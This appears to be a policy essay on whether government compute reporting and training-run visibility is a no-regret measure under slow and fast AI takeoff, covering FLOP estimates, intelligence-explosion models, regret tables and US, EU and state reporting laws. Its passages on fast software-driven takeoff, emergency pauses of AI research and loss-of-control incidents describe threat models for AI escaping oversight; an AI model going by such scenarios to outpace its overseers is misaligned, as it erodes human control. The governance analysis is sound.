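# Compute reporting and training-run visibility as a no-regret measure for slow and fast AI takeoff

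## Compute, training runs and the meaning of takeoff

Compute reporting requires AI developers, or the companies that own their hardware, to tell a public body about large training runs and large computing clusters. "Compute" means computing power. The aim is training-run visibility, which means the government knows who is training large AI models, where, when and on what scale. Supporters often defend reporting as a no-regret measure, one whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks in every scenario they consider. Those scenarios are usually a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable over a period of years, and a fast takeoff, in which the same change takes months or less.

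### How large a training run is

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To set them, the developer feeds the model data, measures how badly it predicts, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. A training run is this whole process, from the first data to later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easy to confuse with the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

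Outsiders can estimate the total from two facts about the model. The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from counting. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule fits pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It misses the compute that a model spends writing practice answers during reinforcement learning, and for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

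The other way to reach the same number is to start from the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip capable of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of running non-stop. The example model would therefore need about 33,000 chip-weeks. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and if they reach 40 percent of their top speed, the figure rises to about 83,000 chip-weeks, or roughly twelve weeks on 7,000 chips. The same work would take a single chip about 1,600 years.

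Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring compute, but they do not think the details matter much. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a 30 percent error equals little more than two months of growth. Deciding which compute to include is harder. They would count only pre-training, partly because later tuning usually added around 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, except for one small robotics model. Long reinforcement-learning runs have since weakened that argument.

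Seven thousand chips scattered around the world could not carry out a large training run with the methods developers have mostly used, because the chips share the work of a single model and must combine their results before each new adjustment of its parameters. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes runs of weeks or months with thousands or even millions of such adjustments. A slow connection anywhere leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers pack specialized chips into one site and join them with very fast links. Such a site is hard to overlook. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts, the class that probably produced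 GPT-4, existed worldwide in 2023.

### Why governments took hold of compute

An AI model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have trouble controlling these. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms almost for free, and Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far a government can control the people who have it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and each chip can serve only one user at a time.

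Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of AI hardware. Large clusters are detectable because of their size and power use. Chips are quantifiable, because an official can count them and look up what each can do. They are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. Finally, the supply chain is extremely concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips at the time of writing.

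Compute reporting is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Developers have relied heavily on this pattern. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Particular skills follow compute much less closely and can appear suddenly, so training compute is a crude guide to danger. Its advantage is that a regulator can know it early, even before training starts, when there is no model to test.

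The main reason to monitor training rather than use is that use is much harder to see. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and a thief who copies the parameters can run the model elsewhere. A model can also do harm inside the company that made it, before any customer uses it.

A satellite image may reveal a data center, but not what the chips inside are doing. Most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, most AI compute already went to inference, or running finished models. Someone who knows what the machines are doing therefore has to tell the government. The United States introduced such a reporting duty in October 2023 through an executive order covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

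### Slow, fast and software-driven takeoff

Authors define takeoff speeds differently, so the same forecast appears under different labels. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested an economic test instead, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test is measurable, but it would give poor early warning, because world output moves only after businesses have put AI to work, and a laboratory could hold a far more capable system well before then.

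Two recent forecasts fall between slow and fast takeoff, in the range Bostrom would have called moderate. Tom Davidson, who modelled the effect of growing compute on AI progress, expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that such progress can be gradual and still frighteningly fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5 years, if no regulation intervenes and laboratories divide their compute as usual.

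For reporting, the useful distinction between slow and fast takeoff is what institutions have time to do. A slow takeoff takes years, so a legislature or regulator can respond between one step and the next. A fast takeoff takes months or less, so governments have to rely on the offices, laws and habits they already have. An eighteen-month takeoff is near the boundary, since it is long enough to use an existing agency well but probably too short to create a new one.

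A software-driven takeoff could be quick or could fizzle, because the term describes only its cause. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI might write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chip factories. A new leading model takes about three months to train, while new chip designs take many months to reach production and accumulate in quantity, and a new factory takes years. A takeoff lasting a few months would therefore almost certainly run on software improvements and on chips that somebody already owns.

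Whether the software loop is strong enough to do this alone is an open question, and the usual way to pose it is with an equation. Write A for the efficiency of AI software and C for the compute that a developer devotes to research. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the resulting model:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

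The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. On the right, δ is the productivity of a researcher, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and β accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. C can be treated as fixed because new chips arrive slowly by comparison. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next and efficiency grows faster than exponentially. If β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. In other words, acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to yield more than one doubling of efficiency. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, but its range of 0.4 to 3.6 extends well to either side of the critical value of 1, so it does very little to settle whether growth would accelerate. They give roughly even odds that software alone could sustain acceleration, setting aside human bottlenecks such as regulation.

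Ord adds an analysis of how long each round of the loop takes. Taken literally, the equation implies that A becomes infinite on a definite date if λ is greater than β. He shows that this cannot happen if each round takes a fixed time, however large the gain per round; the time per round would have to shrink towards zero. This also matters to outside observers, because a loop that includes a three-month training run gives them a large event to notice in each round. Davidson and colleagues point out that improvements made after the main training run take much less time, and a loop that relied on those would give observers far less to see.

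A faster takeoff tends to involve fewer laboratories. In a slow takeoff that depends on ever larger clusters, several companies buy chips from the same suppliers, and those that fall behind have time to catch up. If AI research accelerates itself, the leader's advantage grows. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rival when its research speeds up twelvefold. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken three years. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of AI that improves AI, since it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect a software-driven takeoff to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needed better chips, they would expect Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to share that power,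 and if it needed new factories, perhaps China and the Gulf states too.

### From monitoring AI to watching training runs

The proposal that governments should systematically monitor AI predates the interest in training runs. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted officials to track research papers, test results and the behaviour of products already on the market. They also listed compute as an input to monitor, alongside data, talent and funding, and suggested that governments estimate it from published papers. They said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. This approach required almost nothing of anyone and was workable while companies published the relevant details.

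Shavit's paper two years later addressed a harder case, in which a company or state would break a rule on training if it could still appear to comply. He proposed that chips keep occasional records of the model they are working on, that developers keep a history of each run for inspectors to compare with those records, and that governments trace chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. Such a system could support bans and compulsory safety measures as well as a reporting requirement. He acknowledged that the scheme is worth having only as long as the most advanced models need large-scale training, and that inspectors could not reliably detect runs below a certain size because hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold without the necessary security features.

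Sastry and colleagues distinguished three abilities that the debate had tended to conflate. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence who gets to build what, for instance by subsidizing chips for universities or blocking their export. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule. A government that learns of a planned 10^26 FLOP run has gained only visibility. To stop the run, it would also need legal authority and some means of using it. Enforcement depends on visibility more than the reverse, since no court can punish a violation that nobody knows about, while a government can know a great deal and never act.

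The no-regret claim covers only visibility. Much of its appeal is that people who disagree about licences, export controls or a pause in development might still agree that the government should know what is going on. But the government now needs to know more than it once did. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and especially of progress in automating AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, treat that progress as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and they think the laboratories are best placed to measure it. A list of training runs and their locations covers less, and it reflects a period when making a better model usually meant building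 a bigger cluster. Would knowing who trains models, and where, help in both a slow and a fast takeoff?

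## Why visibility is said to help under both slow and fast takeoff

Supporters of compute reporting think that it would, although few of them set out the whole argument. Different authors defend different parts of it, which together come to five premises:

1. Governments will have to make decisions about advanced AI, and they lack facts that developers and hardware owners already have.
2. Reports on training runs and clusters would give them some of those facts.
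3. In a slow takeoff, officials would have time to act on the reports.
4. In a fast takeoff, officials could use only what they had collected beforehand, so early reports would help then too.
5. Reporting is cheap, so a country loses little if no takeoff happens.

Anyone who accepts all five can support a reporting law now, without first deciding how fast AI will improve.

Hardly anyone disputes that governments lack information about AI. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, argue that developers have the best access to safety information about their own systems, and that policymakers could write better rules if developers shared it. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ord's *Inference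 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a company might make its internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing, and a government would then struggle to tell whether it needed emergency measures.

It is less clear that a list of training runs would fill the gap. Ord wants companies to disclose what their models can do and what they plan next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It makes visibility the first of three priorities for policymakers, but most of the information it calls for is about AI systems doing AI research, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI.

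The limited data available suggest that a software-driven takeoff cannot happen if the compute needed for research experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has enough data to say whether it does, so Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Compute reports would help with this if they broke compute down by purpose, but not if they gave only the total for each run above a threshold. The second premise is therefore true of only some kinds of compute reporting.

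### What "no-regret" means

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a way to judge a choice when nobody can agree on the probabilities. The choice's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any available choice would have given in the same circumstances. A cautious person picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule, called minimax regret, suits arguments about takeoff because forecasters disagree widely about its speed.

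Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later made regret part of a broader method called robust decision making. An analyst tests each plan in many simulated futures, looks for the ones in which it does badly, and changes the plan to cope with them. The resulting plan may be acceptable in nearly all of the futures without being the best in any of them.

Climate planners have a similar problem. Hallegatte (2009), in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, points out that new infrastructure will have to work in a wide range of possible climates, and that engineers can't rely on any single climate model to choose which one to design for. He recommends strategies that cope with most of the possibilities, including no-regret strategies, which bring benefits even if the climate doesn't change. For example, repairing leaking water mains saves water whether the future is wet or dry.

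Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures*, a reference page for coastal planners, requires such measures to have a net benefit in every plausible future. Supporters of compute reporting invoke the same strict standard. *Degrees of Change*, a report on climate risks in Canada, also describes a weaker standard, under which a low-regret option costs so little that a country won't much mind paying for it, even if it proves unnecessary.

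A small example shows which of these terms fits compute reporting. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose reporting imposes a burden of 1 unit in all four situations. It brings 10 units of benefit in a slow takeoff and 5 in a fast takeoff involving several laboratories. In the other two situations, nobody uses the reports. The result without reporting counts as zero in each row.

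| Situation | Benefit of reports | Net result of reporting | Regret of reporting | Regret of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow takeoff | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fast takeoff across several laboratories | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fast takeoff inside one laboratory | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Assigning zero to a takeoff inside one laboratory is pessimistic. It assumes that the company improves its AI on hardware it has already reported and doesn't start another run above the threshold, so officials learn nothing new in time.

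Reporting is low-regret rather than no-regret in this example, because it loses 1 unit wherever nobody uses it. To call it no-regret, a supporter would have to find more than 1 unit of benefit in those rows too, for instance by showing that the reports also help officials plan electricity supply or catch chip smugglers. The largest regret from reporting is 1, against 9 for not reporting, so Savage's rule clearly favours it. People who prefer probabilities reach the same answer if they think a slow takeoff is at least somewhat likely. At a 10 percent chance, the expected benefit from that row alone offsets the burden of reporting.

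This result holds only if reporting causes no large loss in any situation. If reporting worsened a race between countries and did 12 units of harm in some situation, its largest regret would be 13, and not reporting would be the better choice under the same rule.

### The Institute for Progress's low-regret list

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which offers "23 low-regret policy recommendations". "Low-regret" is a weaker term than "no-regret". The paper responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development.

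Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims and found good evidence that AI systems are taking over more research tasks, but mixed evidence that this has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests show its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend of improvement, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speed-up as of August. Fist and colleagues still recommend preparing, because the possible harms are serious and because public pressure could lead to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centers, if those harms appeared before anyone had a plan. Visibility is relevant to the second reason as well as the first, because a government that does not know which data centers matter has little choice but to treat them all alike.

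IFP proposes five criteria for policies in this area. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries;
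- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The criterion about cost is effectively a definition of low regret. The others guard against specific harms that a simple cost estimate might leave out. Compute reporting does well on the criterion about the spread of existing AI, because it concerns training and doesn't limit anyone's use of a finished model. It meets the first criterion less well, because a compute threshold covers harmless large runs as well as dangerous ones. The danger of misuse depends on what powers come with the reports. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed brake on AI research to slow every company except its favourite, but a list of training runs doesn't give it that power.

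IFP recommends compute reporting only in part. Its companion essay, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US export-control agency keep a registry of AI chips, using what chipmakers know about their customers. It also recommends that intelligence agencies find large clusters abroad and learn how foreign competitors use them. Fist, Khan and colleagues would like companies to publish how they divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial inference, but they oppose a legal mandate to do so. They think compulsory disclosure should concentrate on matters such as risk management and safety incidents. The 23 recommendations do not include a general duty to report large training runs.

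Chan and colleagues go further and ask policymakers to consider compulsory, standardized reporting to governments and outside auditors. IFP's voluntary approach is also in tension with its concern for cautious laboratories, because a company that publishes its figures helps rivals that may disclose nothing in return. IFP replies that leading companies already understand most of the general science, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity. But if the public interest is that strong, it supports requiring the figures as much as requesting them.

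Clark (2026) says in issue 468 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that IFP's proposals would help partly by giving countries, especially the United States, more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to supply the information.

### What a report is worth

An extra move has value only if a government might actually make it. Decision theorists apply the same test to information. A report is worth something if it leads somebody to choose differently, and the simplest way to put a number on this is

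value of reporting = p × L − c

where p is the chance that the report changes a decision, L is the loss that the new decision avoids, and c is the cost of reporting. The benefit of 10 units for a slow takeoff in the table could stand for a 10 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 100.

L is often large in arguments about AI because the losses include catastrophes, but it covers only the losses that a better decision would prevent. If a disaster would happen whatever the government did, learning about it earlier adds nothing to L.

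It is also easy to overestimate p, because a report must arrive in time, somebody must understand it, that person or a superior must have the power to act, and the action must work. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success given that the previous ones succeeded, p is about 6 percent. With L at 100 and c at 1, reporting is then worth a little over 5 units. If each step has only a 20 percent chance, p falls to 0.16 percent and reporting loses 0.84 units. Reporting breaks even when p is 1 percent, which requires about a 32 percent chance at each step. A government can therefore make the same report much more valuable by hiring people who understand it or by deciding in advance who may act on it.

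Past experience gives some reason to think p is low. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of tests expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Those events were public, and a confidential notice that a company has begun another large training run would be much easier to ignore.

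One proposal is to agree beforehand on developments that would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would not force an automatic response, because people disagree about what a milestone means even as it happens. Requiring a meeting within a week may be a sensible compromise, since it raises the chance that somebody acts on a report without committing the government to the wrong action.

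The formula leaves out what other people do with the information. A person deciding alone can always ignore a useless report, so it does no harm beyond its cost, but a rival government may react to the same report in ways that leave everyone worse off.

### Decisions in a slow takeoff

A government with years to respond could use reports in several ways, the most basic of which is to check its own compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP covers more and more companies, and regular reports let a regulator see when the list has grown too long to be useful.

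Reports could also help governments decide which models their experts test. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work, and it cannot examine every model. If a developer reports a three-month run before it starts, CAISI has three months to arrange access, choose evaluators and prepare tests. If CAISI first hears of the model when the developer releases it, testing comes too late to affect the release.

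Compute reporting would also help forecasters. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the more robust signals of where AI is going, although more compute does not guarantee a more capable model. They suggest tracking how much training runs cost and whether larger ones still bring improvements. Outsiders must now estimate much of this, and reports would give them, or at least government forecasters, better numbers.

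International agreements need similar records, because a government cannot credibly promise to limit large training runs if it does not know which ones its own companies are carrying out. *The Closing Window* argues that halting AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as slowing or steering it. Records first kept as a modest domestic measure could therefore be useful in a much more ambitious agreement. The paper also notes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have little direct use for a government that relies on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks.

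The third premise is therefore well supported, but it does not show that reporting has to begin now. A slow takeoff leaves time to respond, including time to pass a reporting law. The table compared reporting with never reporting. A government that waited for clearer signs might still gain 8 of the 9 units. The regret of waiting would then be only 1, no more than the regret of collecting reports that nobody uses.

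One good reason to start early even so is that officials cannot easily recognize an acceleration without records from before it began. Several years of ordinary reports would show how often companies usually start large runs and how quickly those runs grow. Whether that baseline justifies the burden of starting early depends on how much warning a government would otherwise get, which is where a fast takeoff matters most to the argument.

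### Decisions in a fast takeoff

A takeoff of a few months leaves no time to set up a reporting office, so reports from before the takeoff might be the only ones available. Chan and colleagues also conclude that governments have to prepare in advance.

In a fast takeoff, officials would face narrower decisions than in a slow one. They would need to know whom to call, and if they wanted to stop some of the work, they would have to name the companies and sites covered by an emergency order. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out with data center operators and AI companies how to pause particular research workloads. That preparation is much easier for an office that already knows who the operators are. A list of them would be especially useful if several laboratories were accelerating at once, because an order that stopped only the best-known company could let another take the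 lead.

A report's usefulness depends on how much has changed since the developer wrote it. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between one quarterly report and the next. Four months is a little shorter than the doubling times that Fist and colleagues cite, which are seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. If capability doubles every month instead, it grows by a factor of 8 between reports.

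Two other studies describe cases slower and faster than monthly doubling. METR (2025), a group that measures AI capabilities, asked 8 forecasting experts and 10 people with strong prediction records about AI progress accelerating to more than three times its previous rate. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full research automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume that research effort keeps yielding as much progress as past data suggest and that no other bottleneck appears.

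| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Doublings in a quarter | Growth in a quarter | Interval that keeps growth to a factor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 4 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| 3 times faster | 40 days | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 1 month |
| 4 times faster | 1 month | 3 | 8 times | 23 days |
| 10 times faster | 12 days | 7.5 | about 180 times | 9 days |

These factors are only as meaningful as the capability measure behind them. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The last column is less sensitive to this problem because it shows only how often developers would have to report to keep officials as well informed as they are at the starting pace. At ten times that pace, developers would have to report about every nine days, before allowing any time to read the reports. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that annual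 assessments would be far too slow under short timelines. They compare the monitoring they have in mind to quantitative finance, where traders follow many indicators as they change.

Some facts go out of date much faster than others. A large data center takes a long time to build, so a list of sites from last quarter would still be mostly right during a takeoff that lasted a few months. A description of the best model could be badly wrong within weeks, and the customer using a rented cluster can change overnight. Quarterly compute reports are therefore better for showing officials where the hardware is and who owns it than for showing them how capable AI has become. Officials would also need the location and ownership of hardware to issue an emergency order.

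Even in a fast takeoff, quarterly reports would not be too slow at first. If the tenfold acceleration over 18 months happened at a constant monthly percentage rate, the pace would have roughly doubled after six months and reached 4.6 times its starting level after a year. The first two quarterly reports would therefore arrive while the pace was still fairly familiar. They would give a useful warning if they included data on something that changed early in the takeoff, such as a sharp shift of compute from serving customers to research, but a list of new training runs might show nothing unusual.

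The fourth premise is therefore true in a limited form. A register of hardware prepared in advance would probably help officials respond, and regular reports might help them notice the takeoff in its early months. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. A simple register is more likely to be ready than most of them, because a government could collect names and addresses long before it had experts who could judge the models.

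### What reporting costs

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for preparing early. If transformative AI arrives soon and a government is unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives decades later, the government has only paid for expertise and monitoring capacity earlier than necessary. They also give the reply that money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present problems, and that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Nobody can count the research projects that people abandon because of a rule. Taken far enough, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any precaution, since there is always some catastrophe it might prevent.

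These objections apply more strongly to licences or compulsory safety measures than to a form that a handful of large companies fill in. *The Closing Window* also predicts that its proposals, which aim to keep the option of restricting AI open, would impose relatively small costs today. But most of the benefit of reporting depends on the government paying people to read the reports, which is also most of the expense. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year so that the government can follow what AI companies are doing. It calls this a minimum and thinks the office would be worth having even without fully automated AI research.

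Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify further problems with using training compute to decide who must comply. Training compute is hard to define. If a run fails halfway and restarts from an earlier point, for example, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work, and different states may decide differently. Companies may adjust their accounting to stay just below the threshold, and regulators may respond with audits that burden everyone without improving safety. A threshold that catches too many companies also distracts officials from the few that matter most.

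Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan do not oppose gathering information. They argue that perhaps the main task of regulation for now is to help the public and the government understand the risks of advanced AI. They object to using a model's properties to trigger regulation, and would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, whatever the size of any single training run.

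The regret of reporting on individual training runs depends on the alternatives considered. The usual definition of a no-regret measure compares it with doing nothing, while Savage compared a choice with every other choice available. Suppose that a reporting duty on large companies costs 1 unit, the same as run-based reporting, but brings 4 units of benefit in a fast takeoff inside one laboratory, because the company has to report whether or not it starts a new run. Its net benefit in that situation is 3, compared with −1 for run-based reporting. Including the company duty as an alternative therefore raises the regret of run-based reporting from 1 to 4, although the costs and benefits of run-based reporting have not changed.

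## What developers must report about their training runs

For a little under fifteen months, the United States had a reporting duty that applied to individual training runs and clusters. The American laws passed since then apply mainly to companies, but they can be mistaken for compute reporting because they use compute to decide which companies they cover. To follow a particular run, a government needs to know who is carrying it out, where, when and on what scale. The laws differ a good deal in how many of those facts they require companies to report.

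### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the training process against attack, who owned the trained model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

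Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 FLOP per second. Together, the two duties covered all four facts about a run, with the hardware's owner reporting the location and the developer reporting the rest.

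The order did not set a regular reporting schedule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency within the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. US companies would have told the Bureau about any run above 10^26 FLOP and any cluster above the hardware threshold, including those they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A run planned six months ahead would normally have appeared in at least one report before it began, but a run that a company decided on and started within the same quarter might have been reported only after it began.

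Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the Bureau's argument that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a powerful model, and that the government could not rely on a model without knowing how well it could withstand such attacks. These reasons had little to do with takeoff. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the rule, and the Bureau never finalized the rule.

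### Why the order had two triggers

The order's two thresholds use different units, but a short calculation connects them. A cluster that performs 10^20 FLOP per second for a whole day, or 86,400 seconds, completes 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^26 it needs

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^24) ≈ 11.6 days

at full capacity. At 40 percent of full capacity, a more realistic figure for a real run, it needs about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore picked out hardware that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

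Smaller clusters can do the same work more slowly. The chip counts below assume Nvidia H100s running at just under 10^15 FLOP per second each.

| Peak speed of cluster (FLOP per second) | Approximate number of H100s | Days to 10^26 FLOP at full capacity | Days at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 32,000 | 36 | 90 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 23 | 58 |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 12 | 29 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 300,000 | 4 | 10 |

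A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP in three months on a cluster with only about a third of the reportable speed. The cluster duty would not have applied, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the run. A company could also use a 100,000-chip site to serve customers or run many small experiments without ever carrying out a reportable run. It would still have had to report the site under the cluster duty, which matters if it later uses the site for something else.

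The duties also applied at different times. A cluster takes a long time to build and stays where it is, so its owner could report it well before anyone had decided which model to train there. Because developers often rent their hardware, the two reports could also come from different companies.

The order's cluster threshold did not specify whether to measure a chip's speed with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and a chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. About 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold at the 8-bit speed, instead of 100,000 at the 16-bit speed. This twofold difference between reasonable readings of the rule weakens Heim and Koessler's reassurance that small measurement errors equal only a few months of growth.

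### The European Union's two-week deadline

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American order's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

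Without the second of those starting points, a developer could wait until a model crossed the threshold and then take the full two weeks to notify the Commission. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilization, passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days. By the end of the two weeks that followed, training would have used nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act's preamble closes most of this gap. It notes that large runs require planning and allocating compute in advance, so a developer can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A company that books a cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run has no good reason to wait until the run reaches 10^25 FLOP before notifying the Commission.

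The Commission uses the notice to classify the model. In the notice, the developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission concludes that it does, the developer has further duties, such as testing the model and protecting it from theft. Developers must also keep technical documentation, and hand it over on request, that includes the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. A government could work out a good deal about the size of the cluster from those figures, but the Act doesn't require the developer to say where the cluster is.

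The notification duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from August 2026. But a company that trains a model outside the EU and never offers it there does not count as a provider under the Act, so the Commission may never learn of the model.

### State laws that register companies instead

Three American states now use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold in the Illinois law matches the one in Biden's order, according to the law firm McDermott's commentary *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The order required companies to report training that crossed the threshold, whereas the state laws classify those companies as "frontier developers", with duties that mostly concern their safety practices, released models and accidents.

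California's law, SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a short report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. California has no registry of developers, and none of these duties requires a company to announce a training run.

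The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use enough compute to reach the Act's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by labeling those stages as something other than training. In principle, then, a company falls under the Act on the day it starts its first sufficiently large run. The Act requires large developers to register, rather than to give notice when that run starts.

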